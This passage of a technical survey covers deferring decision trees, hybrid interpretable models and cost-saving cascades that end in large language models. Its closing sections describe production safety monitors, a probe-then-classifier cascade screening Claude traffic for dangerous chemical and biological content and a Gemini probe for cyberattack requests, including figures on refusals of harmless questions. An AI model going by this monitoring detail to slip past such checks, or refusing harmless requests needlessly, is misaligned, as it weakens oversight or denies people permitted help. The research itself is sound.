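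Heile and colleagues train their trees with this rule. At each branch, their program tries every available question, completes a rough tree under each one, and keeps the question with the lowest total. They also prove that if $n$ cases reach a deferring leaf in the best possible tree, and each extra leaf adds $\tau$ to the total, then an ordinary tree would need at least $1 + \eta n/\tau$ leaves to make the same predictions as the fallback on those cases. With 1,000 cases, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\tau = 5$, that is 11 leaves. The program takes shortcuts, so this guarantee doesn't cover the trees it builds.

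There are other ways to combine a tree with a black box. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees* (2023) trains a shallow tree to make its least accurate leaf as accurate as possible, then extends the leaves with models such as XGBoost. The tree's explanation counts as valid when XGBoost gives the same prediction as the tree, so checking the explanation requires running XGBoost on the case. *Policy Trees for Prediction* uses a readable tree to choose which model, if any, to use for each case. People can see why a case went to a given model, but they may not be able to understand how that model makes its prediction.

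### A second tree for the cases the first one defers

Multistage Defer Trees, Heile and colleagues' method, puts several deferring trees in a row. Training goes as follows:

1. Train a fallback, such as XGBoost, on all the training cases.
2. Train a tree whose leaves either answer or defer to that fallback.
3. Find the cases that the tree defers. Stop if there are none.
4. Give these cases full weight and all other cases less.
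5. Train a new fallback and a new tree with these weights, and repeat until the set of deferred cases stops shrinking or the number of trees reaches a limit.

If trees remain in use and some cases still reach the end, the program retrains the fallback once more with the latest weights.

A second tree can help even if the first was already as good as possible. One reason is that the second tree handles all the deferred cases together. If three leaves defer and the same question would help in each, extending the first tree means adding that question three times, while a second tree needs it only once.

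The weight of a case that the trees have already answered is

$$w = (1-\mu)(1+d)^{-\gamma}.$$

Here $d$ is the smallest change to the case that would get it deferred, measured in percentiles, and $\mu$ and $\gamma$ are settings. If the trees defer everyone below the 30th percentile of income, an applicant at the 50th percentile has $d = 0.2$ and one at the 90th has $d = 0.6$. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 4$, their weights are 0.39 and 0.12. Ferry and colleagues, whose method is described in the previous section, give all answered cases the same weight.

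The finished sequence is also a rule list, since each leaf that gives a prediction can become one rule. The two-tree example from the start of the report has 13 leaves, five of which defer, so it converts to eight rules.

### Why the weights matter

A tree learns where to defer by comparing its own errors with the fallback's on the training data. This comparison favours the fallback if it has overfitted. Suppose the outcomes of 50 similar borrowers are close to random, but XGBoost has memorised 45 of them. No small tree can match its apparent 90% accuracy, so the tree defers the whole group. On new borrowers of the same kind, XGBoost is right about half the time. Training the next fallback only on the deferred cases would add to the overfitting, as it would with Ferry and colleagues' rules, so nearby cases that were not deferred keep some weight in the training.

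Heile and colleagues support this with the error rates of single deferring trees on new data. On a bike rental dataset, the error rate was 1.6% for the cases the tree answered and 14.9% for those it deferred. On a phishing website dataset, the rates were 0.7% and 11.8%. But the deferred cases are also the hard ones, so a large difference would appear even if the fallback had not overfitted.

Another of their tests suggests that overfitting is a smaller problem than this. They trained the trees against predictions from copies of the fallback that had not been trained on the same cases, which removes the unfair advantage. Accuracy stayed the same on one of six datasets and fell slightly on the other five, with the largest drop, one point, on California house prices. The weights may already have dealt with the overfitting.

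The weights did not make the XGBoost fallback noticeably more accurate, either, when Heile and colleagues compared the reweighted and original versions on the deferred cases from ten datasets. The reweighted version was often smaller, though. For a deferred phishing case, the number of yes-or-no comparisons fell from about 4,100 to 2,600. Removing parts of the model that deferred cases could never reach lowered it to 2,000, which is still far too many for a person to follow.

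### Results on 25 datasets

With XGBoost as the fallback, the trees came within 2 points of XGBoost's accuracy on all 25 datasets while deferring about 40% of cases. The older hybrid methods had to defer most cases to get that close.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a single tree that never defers was already within 2 points on 17 of the 25 datasets, so the other eight are the real test. When Heile and colleagues capped the deferral rate at 25%, only Rl, a dataset from a machine-learning competition, remained more than 2 points behind.

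The best result is probably the one on California house prices, where the task was to predict whether a price was high. A single tree was 88.9% accurate and XGBoost was 91.0% accurate. The deferring trees also reached 91.0% while sending 21% of cases to XGBoost. No competing method reached that accuracy while deferring 25% of cases or fewer.

The simplest competitor was logistic regression with an ordinary confidence threshold, which defers when the predicted probability is close to 0.5. Heile and colleagues plot this comparison but don't tabulate it. The deferring trees beat logistic regression and all the other competitors on four datasets where XGBoost was more than 2 points better than a single tree. Logistic regression probably did worse because it uses a weighted total of the inputs, which can't represent inputs whose effects depend on each other unless someone adds the combinations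 by hand. When this makes the model confidently wrong, it keeps the case instead of deferring it. Like any confidence threshold, this one also doesn't account for how well the fallback model would do.

Heile and colleagues chose the settings for each deferral limit partly by counting how many test cases each version deferred, without checking whether its answers were right. Using the training data instead gave nearly the same results, except on a dataset of only 108 coupon offers.

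A low deferral rate can also come with a large model. On the phishing data, three settings all gave 97.0% accuracy. One used 4 leaves and deferred 58% of cases, another used 41 leaves and deferred 23%, and the third used 218 leaves and deferred 9%. The third has the highest transparency, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind. People could still follow individual decisions. With up to half of all cases deferred, the trees could get within 2 points of XGBoost on every dataset, with an average of at most 7.5 questions per case.

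### Whether the tree has to know about the fallback

Heile and colleagues let the fallback influence every question in the tree. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) tests whether this is necessary by comparing three ways to train a single deferring tree.

Exact search looks for the tree with the lowest total of errors, deferral penalties and leaf penalties. Like CORELS, it skips branches of the search that provably cannot contain the best tree. The option to defer changes only how the search scores a leaf. The search is slow, and it ran out of memory on the two largest datasets, which have about 8,000 and 10,000 cases.

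Conversion first grows an ordinary tree with CART, the standard method since 1984, without taking the fallback into account. It then changes a leaf to "defer" wherever deferring is better under the rule above. Schwartz and colleagues meant conversion only as a simple baseline.

The third method accounts for deferral while growing the tree. CART chooses questions that separate the classes well. The modified version also favors questions that separate cases where the fallback is informative from cases where it isn't. It measures how informative the fallback is within a group by taking the share of positive cases that the fallback labels positive and subtracting the share of negative cases that it labels positive. If the fallback flags 80% of the borrowers who default and 30% of those who repay, the difference is 0.5. When the difference is no greater than the deferral penalty, the score is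 the same as CART's.

The table shows average accuracy on 15 datasets. The first row averages the best accuracy available at every level of transparency. The other rows set a minimum transparency on the training data.

| Transparency | Exact search | Ordinary tree, converted | Grown with deferral in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all levels | 85.39% | 84.86% | 85.44% |
| At least 25% | 86.08% | 85.46% | 85.15% |
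| At least 50% | 85.36% | 85.25% | 84.62% |
| At least 75% | 84.13% | 83.93% | 83.01% |

The simple baseline did about as well as the others. On five datasets, the overall scores were identical to one decimal place. The largest difference was 11 points, on sonar readings, but that test set had only 63 cases. No method was consistently best on the small datasets.

Exact search guarantees the best total only on the training data. Its trees were about half a point better than converted trees on that data but a third of a point worse on new data, so the extra searching seems mostly to have fitted noise.

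These averages leave out the three MONK problems, artificial puzzles on which exact search has a built-in advantage. The answer to such a puzzle can depend on whether two features match, in which case asking about either feature alone reveals nothing. Because CART chooses one question at a time, it can easily miss the right first question. On the first puzzle, exact search scored 100% and the converted tree scored 94%.

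The experiment may also understate how much a fallback can add. Schwartz and colleagues reduced each numerical measurement to a yes-or-no feature, above or below the median, to suit exact search. For most datasets, the fallback also had to learn from these reduced features.

### The bound, and a case where conversion fails

Schwartz and colleagues explain the close results with a theorem. Suppose the fallback is equally accurate on every kind of case, and CART has found the best tree that never defers, with an error rate of $R$. At any deferral rate, the converted tree's error rate is then at most $R(1-2R)$ above that of the best deferring tree. (Strictly, the comparison is between the trade-offs that a deferral penalty can find.)

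Let $R$ be 10%, and let $z$ be the loss from deferring one case, which is the fallback's error rate plus the penalty.

- The converted tree can defer nothing, for a total of 0.10, or everything, for a total of $z$. Its total is therefore no higher than the smaller of the two.
- In any leaf of any tree, the majority label is wrong at most half the time. Deferring the leaf can therefore reduce its cost to $2z$ times its errors at best, so no tree can get its total below $2z \times 0.10$.
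- The two limits are furthest apart when $z$ is 0.10. They are then 0.10 and 0.02, which leaves a gap of 8 points.

The worst case is $R = 25\%$, where the gap is 12.5 points. This is much larger than the differences in the table, so the bound is consistent with the results but does little to explain them.

The theorem's main assumption also looks doubtful for real data. In Heile and colleagues' tests, XGBoost was right on 95% of all bike-rental cases but only 81% of those the trees deferred. The theorem has an extra term for such unevenness, which loosens the bound further. A more likely explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it, is that the fallback's advantage is usually largest where the classes are most mixed, and an ordinary tree already separates those cases from the rest.

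The theorem suggests how to make conversion fail. Schwartz and colleagues built a dataset with 2,000 cases and 13 yes-or-no features. Twelve features are unreliable hints about a hidden class, and the label matches that class 75% of the time. The thirteenth feature is "yes" where the fallback is always right and "no" where the fallback guesses at random.

The thirteenth feature carries no information about the label, so CART has no reason to split on it. The fallback is then right on about 75% of the cases the converted tree defers, which is no better than the best possible prediction from the hints. A tree that splits on the thirteenth feature can defer exactly the "yes" half and could reach 87.5% accuracy, with 100% on that half and up to 75% on the other. Both exact search and the modified CART clearly beat conversion here.

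A real fallback could be uneven in this way if, say, a hospital trained it on records from only one of its two sites. Schwartz and colleagues have not found a real dataset that shows the effect, and they suggest measuring the unevenness first to decide whether the more complicated training is worthwhile.

The choice between trees and rule lists seems to matter just as little. Frost and colleagues found that lists did better than trees, but they compared one version of each, and the two versions differed in transparency. When Schwartz and colleagues compared trees and lists at equal transparency, the difference was at most 0.4 points on three of the four largest datasets and almost nothing on the fourth with ordinary trees or modified ones.

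### Identifying birds

Schwartz and colleagues also tried deferring trees on photographs of birds. A tree can't usefully split on single pixels, so they used a *concept bottleneck*. A neural network uses each photograph to estimate 112 features that people can understand, such as whether the bill is black. A second model then uses only these features to identify the bird as one of 200 species.

That second model is often another neural network, which defeats much of the purpose. Schwartz and colleagues replaced it with a converted tree up to eight questions deep, the minimum depth that allows one leaf per species. The tree's fallback was a large image network that works directly from the pixels.

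The tree classified 57% of the pictures by itself, and the whole system was as accurate as a concept bottleneck whose second model was a neural network with about 60,000 parameters. In one example, the tree identifies a green kingfisher without help. A belted kingfisher gets the same answers to the first four questions, but its grey back leads to a leaf that defers to the image network, which identifies it correctly.

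The comparison here is with another concept bottleneck model, and such models tend to be less accurate than an unrestricted network. The tree also explains only what happens after the first network has estimated the features. If that network mistakes a brown bill for a black one, the path through the tree is easy to read but describes the wrong bird.

### A penalty or a hard limit

As the previous section showed, a penalty for deferral can miss a level of transparency that can be reached with a hard limit. With a tree, this happens because the tree defers either all the cases in a leaf or none of them.

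Suppose a tree has three leaves that could defer, and the limit is 40% of all cases:

| Leaf | Share of cases | Errors removed by deferring | Errors removed per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3.0 points | 0.100 |
| B | 20% | 1.9 points | 0.095 |
| C | 20% | 1.8 points | 0.090 |

As the penalty falls, the leaves start to defer in the order of the last column, beginning with leaf A. Adding B raises the deferral rate to 50%, which is over the limit, so the best result from any penalty is to defer A alone, which removes 3.0 points. Deferring B and C would remove 3.7 points and exactly meet the 40% limit, but any penalty low enough to defer both also defers A.

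Choosing the best set of leaves under a strict limit is a *knapsack problem*, like packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Knapsack problems are hard to solve in general but easy for a tree with a few dozen leaves.

In theory, using a penalty instead of a hard limit on deferrals can greatly reduce accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues give an example with seven cases, a perfect fallback and trees that ask only one question. The useful options are to defer none and make three errors, defer three and make two, defer four and make one, or defer all seven and make none. The second option is never the best under any penalty. At a penalty of half an error per deferral, for instance, its total is 3.5, compared with 3 for deferring none or four. A user who allows at most three deferrals therefore gets three errors with a penalty and two with a hard limit, a difference of 14 percentage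 points in accuracy. In larger examples of the same kind, the difference approaches 25 points.

On 13 datasets, a hard limit improved average accuracy over a penalty by only 0.27 points for the shallowest trees and 0.09 points for the deepest. Deeper trees have more and smaller leaves, so a penalty misses fewer of the possible trade-offs between accuracy and transparency. A hard limit still avoids the need to search for a penalty that produces the promised transparency.

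### The case for using no fallback

Rudin argues that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, in which case the simple model needs no fallback. Later work gives a theoretical reason why the two often don't conflict.

The *Rashomon set* contains all the models of a given kind that are almost as accurate as the best one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model.

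One can picture models as points on a map, where nearby models make similar predictions. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a mile. If the region of good models is large enough to contain a circle with a one-mile radius, the simple model nearest to the circle's centre must also be good. A smaller region might contain no simple model.

Noisy data tends to make this region larger. If a model is wrong on about 30% of 2,000 test cases, chance typically shifts its measured error rate up or down by about one percentage point, so many different models look equally good. At an error rate of 1%, the typical shift is only about 0.2 percentage points.

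*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova, Rudin and two colleagues, describes how noise makes measured errors vary more from sample to sample, which leads analysts to compensate by choosing a simpler kind of model. A larger fraction of these simpler models is close to the best of their kind. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that they stand in for many good models of the original, more complex kind, so an even simpler model that is about as accurate probably exists.

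The argument's weak point is that it compares models only with others "of their kind". Many shallow trees can perform almost as well as the best shallow tree while all of them perform much worse than XGBoost. The argument also depends on simple models being able to approximate the complex ones closely, which a sceptic would dispute. Rudin states this condition in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) and adds that problems without noise may not have as many good models.

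### Single trees against XGBoost

Heile and colleagues, who include Rudin, directly compared a carefully optimised single tree with XGBoost and with the deferring trees, which could defer at most 25% of cases. This table shows the results.

| Dataset | Single tree | XGBoost | Deferring trees | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aging (doctor visits) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 80.3% | 0% |
| Abalone (sex of a shellfish) | 63.1% | 63.2% | 63.3% | 0% |
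| HELOC (credit risk) | 70.5% | 71.2% | 70.6% | 6% |
| Adult (income) | 86.0% | 87.0% | 86.7% | 22% |
| Spambase (spam email) | 92.5% | 95.3% | 95.0% | 19% |
| Wine (quality) | 83.4% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 20% |
| Rl (competition data) | 76.1% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 14% |

On Aging and Abalone, the fallback adds nothing, and the training procedure automatically stopped using it. The HELOC difference of about 0.6 points is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. A single tree does meaningfully worse on Wine and Rl, where it is 5 and 7 points behind.

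The single tree was ahead of XGBoost, or less than a point behind it, on 12 of the 25 datasets. These include the datasets where a readable decision matters most to the person affected: the difference was 0.3 points for predicting reoffending and 0.1 for credit card default. The results for Frost and colleagues' rule lists, which answered nearly every case in the reoffending and credit-risk data, are consistent with this. The large differences are mostly on datasets about subjects such as wine, spam and telescope images. A handful of datasets isn't enough to be sure, but Rudin's position looks strongest for the decisions she is most concerned about.

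Noise explains part of this pattern. A lack of noise makes it possible for XGBoost to beat the tree, but doesn't guarantee it. In tic-tac-toe, the finished board determines whether a player has won, so there is no noise, and XGBoost scored 100% against the tree's 94%. But both scored 100% on another noise-free puzzle, in which exactly two of six features must have a certain value.

A tree used alone can also be large. When Heile and colleagues set the penalty for deferring so high that their trees never deferred on the phishing data, the trees were 91.4% accurate with 4 leaves, 94.2% with 29 and 95.2% with 293. XGBoost reached 97.3%. The 4-leaf tree, which is small enough to memorise, was therefore about 6 points less accurate than XGBoost, roughly three times the gap for the 293-leaf tree.

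Even when a single tree isn't enough, the last model can still be interpretable. Heile and colleagues also ended the sequence with an ordinary decision tree, so that people could read every decision. In most cases, this performed much better than a near-optimal single tree. They tried an explainable boosting machine as well, which adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs, so people can inspect each contribution. As a fallback, it nearly matched XGBoost on some datasets but did clearly worse on bike rentals and phishing.

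Whether a tree alone is enough can change when a better black box appears. For predicting which customers will leave a company, a single tree was 94.2% accurate and XGBoost 95.7%. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables, reached 97.2%, which doubled the gap to 3 points. With at most 25% of cases deferred to TabPFN, the trees reached 96.8%, more than XGBoost alone.

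## Cascades that end in a language model

XGBoost, the usual fallback in the previous section, runs quickly on an ordinary computer. A large language model is far slower and more expensive. In *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that the largest Llama model of the day took 3.6 seconds to process a document of 8,192 tokens on a server with eight high-end graphics processors. Processing a million such documents an hour would take 1,000 of these servers and cost more than $30,000 an hour.

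Labelled examples are often scarce as well. The rule lists and trees described so far learned from cases with known answers, but many people turn to a language model because they have none. They can write an instruction such as "Is this review positive?" and start at once. If they later want a simple first stage, they need training data for it, and the obvious source is the language model's answers.

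### Which first stages a person can read

Four kinds of model commonly go in front of a language model:

- **Logistic regression on word counts.** The inputs are the words in a text. If "excellent" has a weight of 1.2 and "boring" has −1.5, a review containing both scores −0.3, which means a 43% chance of being positive. A person can check this sum, although the full list of weights may run to thousands of words.
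- **A small neural network.** The usual choice is BERT, which has 110 million weights in its standard version. Nobody can follow how it reaches an answer.
- **A linear probe.** This does the same arithmetic as logistic regression, but its inputs are a larger model's internal activations. The formula is simple, but the inputs have no names, so the sum explains nothing to a reader.
- **A smaller language model.** It can write out a reason for its answer, but there is no guarantee that the reason describes how it got there.

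Only the word-count model offers transparency in the sense used here. People choose the other three to save money or time.

### The break-even point

As the first section showed, a cascade costs $c_1 + d\,c_2$ per case on average, where $d$ is the deferral rate. That is less than $c_2$, the cost of always calling the language model, exactly when

$$c_1 < (1-d)\,c_2.$$

A cascade saves money only if the first model costs less per case than the price of a language model call times the share of calls it avoids. The saving, as a share of the cost of sending every case to the language model, is $1 - d - c_1/c_2$, where $d$ is the share of cases passed to the language model, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per case of the first model and the language model. If a call costs one cent and the first model costs a fifth of a cent, the cascade saves money only if it avoids more than 20% of calls, and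 avoiding 60% saves 40% of the cost. Logistic regression costs almost nothing to run, so each avoided call saves nearly its full price.

The same test applies to a model in the middle of a longer cascade, but it counts only the cases that reach that model. With several gates, one must also decide how to divide the budget among them. Bouchard proves that at the best settings, the accuracy gained per unit of extra cost is the same at every threshold. Otherwise, one could gain accuracy at the same total cost by deferring a little more at one gate and a little less at another.

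Prices from *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Tyler Burleigh's study of automatic scoring at Khan Academy, illustrate the formula. Costs are in dollars per 1,000 decisions, as of spring 2026.

| Small model, then large model | Small model's cost | Large model's cost | Deferred | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.64 | 9.49 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 6.88 | 47% | 49% |
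| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 5.59 | 13% | 81% |

The GPT pair deferred nearly half of its cases and still halved the cost, because the small model costs so little. In the Claude pair, the small model accounts for over 70% of the cascade's cost, so deferring even fewer cases would save little.

These savings come from comparing each cascade with its own large model, which can make a cascade look like a better choice than it is. Claude Haiku alone reached an agreement score (kappa) of 0.783 for $1.64, while the whole GPT cascade reached 0.763 for about $3.54. The difference in kappa could be due to chance, but Haiku cost less than half as much, so using it alone would have been better than using the GPT cascade. The Gemini cascade did improve on Haiku alone, reaching the same kappa for about $1.09.

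Cascades save time less evenly than they save money, because a deferred case has to wait for both models. With the GPT pair, the median wait fell from 3.4 to 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 5% of decisions took at least 10.5 seconds, compared with 11.2 for the large model alone.

The formula leaves out some costs. Deferred texts may be longer than average and so cost more to process, and the labels used to set the threshold also cost money. Any extra computation for the gate is included in $c_1$. The mathematics cascade described earlier cost more than the large model alone because it sampled ten answers per problem.

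### FrugalGPT and the cost argument

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) popularized the use of cascades to cut language-model bills. At the time, a small business answering 360,000 customer questions a month with GPT-4 would have paid over $21,000. Prices for different commercial models differed by up to a factor of 100, so using GPT-4 only where it was needed could save a lot of money.

FrugalGPT tries up to three models in a fixed order. After each answer, a small neural network uses the question and the answer to score how likely the answer is to be right. In one test, the task was to tell from a news headline whether the price of gold was rising, falling, unchanged or not mentioned. The program first sent the headline to GPT-J, a small open model, and kept its answer if the score was above 0.96. If not, it sent the headline to a second cheap model, J1-Large, and kept that answer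 if the score was above 0.37. It sent the remaining headlines to GPT-4. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5 points more accurate.

In the best-known result, a cascade could match GPT-4 on the headlines for 98% less money. The savings were 73% for spotting sentences in which a court overrules an earlier case, and 59% for answering questions about a passage of text, where the comparison was with GPT-3.

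The break-even formula implies that, with a saving of 98%, at most about 2% of headlines could have gone to GPT-4. Cheap models were good enough for almost the whole dataset, given a scorer that caught their mistakes. But that scorer was trained on labelled headlines, and a network that can detect whether "down" is the right label for a headline is nearly a classifier itself, so some of the saving may come from the labels rather than the cascade. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs labelled examples similar to the cases it will handle, and that training is only worthwhile if there are enough of those cases.

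### A cascade that learns from its last stage

Online cascade learning, the method of Nie and colleagues, needs no human labels. It has three models: logistic regression, BERT and a language model, which was GPT-3.5 Turbo in the main experiments. The texts arrive one at a time, and the program handles each as follows:

1. With a small probability that shrinks over time, it sends the text straight to the language model.
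2. Otherwise, the logistic regression computes its class probabilities. A tiny network, which serves as the gate, turns these into an estimated chance that the answer is wrong. If that chance is no more than 50%, the answer is final.
3. If it is higher, BERT classifies the text and a second gate makes the same check.
4. If BERT also defers, the language model gives the final answer.
5. Whenever the language model has answered, the program saves the text with that answer and uses it to update both small models and their gates.

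At the start, the small models have not been trained on the task. On a stream of film reviews, the language model classified all of the first 160. After about 4,000 reviews, it was classifying only 30%, and BERT was classifying most of the rest.

The table gives results from 2024 on four tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, so the accuracies are of historical interest, but the pattern across tasks probably still holds.

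| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | Cascade | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 94.2% | 92.5% | about 70% |
| Hate speech in forum posts | 83.3% | 82.7% | about 90% |
| Seven emotions (ISEAR) | 70.3% | 69.8% | about 30% |
| Checking factual claims (FEVER) | 80.0% | 78.5% | about 20% |

The savings shrink as the tasks get harder for the small models. Logistic regression can learn that "boring" suggests a bad review, but word counts are little help in judging whether a claim is true. Logistic regression trained on GPT-3.5's answers and used alone was only about 57% accurate on the factual claims, where guessing would give about 50%.

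Accuracy is a poor measure for the hate speech task because only about one post in nine is hateful. Labeling every post harmless would be 89% accurate, better than either the cascade or GPT-3.5. The share of hateful posts found is a more useful measure. The cascade found 82.4% and GPT-3.5 found 83.3%, so the 90% saving lowered that share only slightly.

Towards the end of the stream, the cascade avoided 90% of the calls to the language model, but logistic regression, the only readable model, answered just 30% of the posts. BERT, which is also unreadable, answered another 60%. A design with only logistic regression and the language model would be easier to describe to an auditor, but it would have to defer many of the posts that BERT answered.

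The method's limits, according to Warren and Dras, include treating the language model's answers as correct and needing a task that logistic regression can handle. On the emotion task, about 30% of the language model's answers were wrong, and the small models were still trained on them (a later section covers what this means for auditing). The gates are also trained to predict only whether a small model will disagree with the language model, so they can't identify cases where the small model is right and the language model is wrong.

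The way the program collects examples is another weakness. Once the random checks in step 1 have nearly stopped, the language model receives only texts that both small models defer. If the logistic regression is confidently wrong about some kind of text, nothing corrects it. Nie and colleagues tested two kinds of drift, and neither lowered accuracy much. Holding back all comedy reviews until the last third of the stream changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and sorting the reviews from short to long lowered it by 0.5. But comedy reviews mostly use the same words of praise and complaint as other reviews, so holding them back is a fairly easy test.

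A proof also shows that the average penalty per text, counting both errors and deferrals, approaches that of the best fixed policy. The proof assumes a convex loss, which logistic regression has but BERT doesn't, so it doesn't strictly cover the cascade in the experiments.

### Why generated text hides a model's confidence

When a language model's answer is longer than a single letter, the usual confidence score is an average over its token probabilities. These probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, but the gate needs an estimate of whether the answer is right.

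Suppose a model writes a six-word sentence that ends in the wrong year. It gives the first five words 99% each and the year 50%, for an average of 91%. In a second, correct answer, it gives each word only 85% because it could have phrased the answer in several ways. Averaging therefore scores the wrong answer higher. Using the least certain token would fix this example, but in a long answer that token may only reflect a choice between two synonyms. Neither method was consistently better in Bouchard's tests. Averaging the uncertainty gave cascades a larger gain on SimpleQA (8.2 points against 7.0), while using the least certain token did better on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions (6.4 against 5.7).

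Reasoning before answering adds to the problem, because once a model has written out a faulty calculation, the wrong result follows from the text and its probability can be close to 100%. Small models can also assign high probability to everything they write. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found the same near-zero token uncertainty for right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them. Fine-tuning with a method such as Gatekeeper might help, but it requires access to the model's weights.

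Customers of commercial models often can't see the token probabilities. As of April 2026, Anthropic did not provide them, and OpenAI disabled them for its reasoning models. One alternative is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, which multiplies $c_1$. Another is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which adds almost nothing to the cost.

Burleigh tested stated confidence on 2,100 decisions about whether students had explained a piece of mathematics correctly. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

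| Small model | AUROC | Different values used |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.76 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.68 | 3 |

Earlier models were much worse at this. A study that Burleigh cites found 0.51 for GPT-3 and 0.63 for GPT-4. Gemini Flash Lite nearly always gave a number close to 100, which left hardly any thresholds to choose from. Its cascade was the only one that performed measurably worse than its large model.

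Some of the decisions on which Claude Haiku had low confidence were also hard for people and for the fallback model, Claude Opus. Haiku was less confident on the tenth of decisions where the three human markers had disagreed. On the 139 decisions that Haiku deferred, Opus raised kappa from 0.21 to 0.47, still far below its average of 0.82. Some of these decisions may have no clear answer.

### Combining cascades with routers

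*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, by Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, proposes a system that combines the two methods. At every step, the system estimates the quality of the best answer it would get from each possible set of models and subtracts the cost of running that set, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

Suppose a small model has a cost of 0.5 and an estimated quality of 0.5, and a large model has a cost of 1 and an estimated quality of 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the small model scores 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, the large one scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and running both scores 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, so the program starts with the large model. If the large model's estimated quality drops to 0.1 once the program sees its answer, the program can still try the small model. With $\lambda = 1$, the small model scores 0, the large one −0.2 and both together −0.7, so the program starts with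 the small model.

The table compares this with simpler methods. Each score is the average quality, in percent, over a range of budgets. The second column shows the score from picking between single models at random in the best proportions.

| Task and models | Random mix | Router | Threshold cascade | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench), ten models | 40.5 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 54.1 |
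| Mathematics and programming, Qwen | 45.2 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 58.2 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 61.7 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 64.8 |

The threshold cascade did worse than a random mix on two of the four tasks. On SWE-Bench, the gate's only signal was whether the model's code passed the tests, so a threshold could either accept every answer or keep paying for more models until one passed. This wastes a lot of money on a bug that none of them can fix. The combined method stops when further attempts no longer look worth the money.

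The combined method's 14-point advantage over the random mix on SWE-Bench depends on an unusually good gate, which ran the same tests that the researchers used to score the answers. A company fixing a new bug would not have those tests. On the multiple-choice tasks, where the program judged quality from token probabilities, the combined method was barely better than a plain router. These results suggest that improving the information about each answer matters more than refining the rule that uses it.

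Results from late 2026 are also mixed. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) put small decision-making models in front of two Qwen language models, and most of the cascades were not measurably more accurate than the better of their two models. When one first stage was only 60% accurate, the cascade with the best thresholds deferred 95% of cases to the larger Qwen model, which limits any savings to 5%. On another dataset, the same first stage was 86% accurate and a Qwen model was 91% accurate. The cascade reached 93% while deferring a quarter of the cases, although the two-point gain was within the margin of error.

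### A probe that screens all traffic

Anthropic uses a cascade to check conversations with its Claude models for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads the activations Claude already computes while writing its answer, so running the probe takes almost no extra compute. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. The system then decides whether to block the answer using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

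During a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges. Blocking every exchange the probe flagged would have led to about 110 times as many refusals.

The table compares this system with three earlier designs.

| Design | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Traffic refused |
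|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate checks of questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads every exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a smaller language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The break-even formula explains why the probe reduced computation so much. In the third design, the first stage used about a third as much computation per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The first stage therefore accounted for 77% of the total computation, and no choice of threshold could have saved more than two-thirds of the computation needed to run the second stage on every exchange. When the first stage uses almost no computation, the saving can approach 94.5%, the share of second-stage calls avoided. Some of the improvement in the table came from a more efficient second-stage classifier, which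 had already cut computation to a third before any saving from the first cascade.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first published version. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless questions, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is only about a third. The 0.05% includes every refusal, some of which were presumably justified.

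Anthropic's cascade defers every exchange the probe scores as suspicious, including those it scores as almost certainly harmful, so the probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't block one. If the probe gives three exchanges a 2%, 50% and 98% chance of being harmful, the system defers the second and third. A confidence threshold would defer only the second, because the probe is unsure only about that one.

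*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested the other arrangement at Google DeepMind, for requests related to cyberattacks. A probe decides the cases with very low or very high scores, and a language model decides those in between, much like the linear models with two cut-offs described earlier. Deferring 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than either model alone, though with wide error bars. The paper also reports that the combination beat the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the break-even formula, that setting must have deferred no more than about 2% of cases, unless the deferred requests were unusually short.

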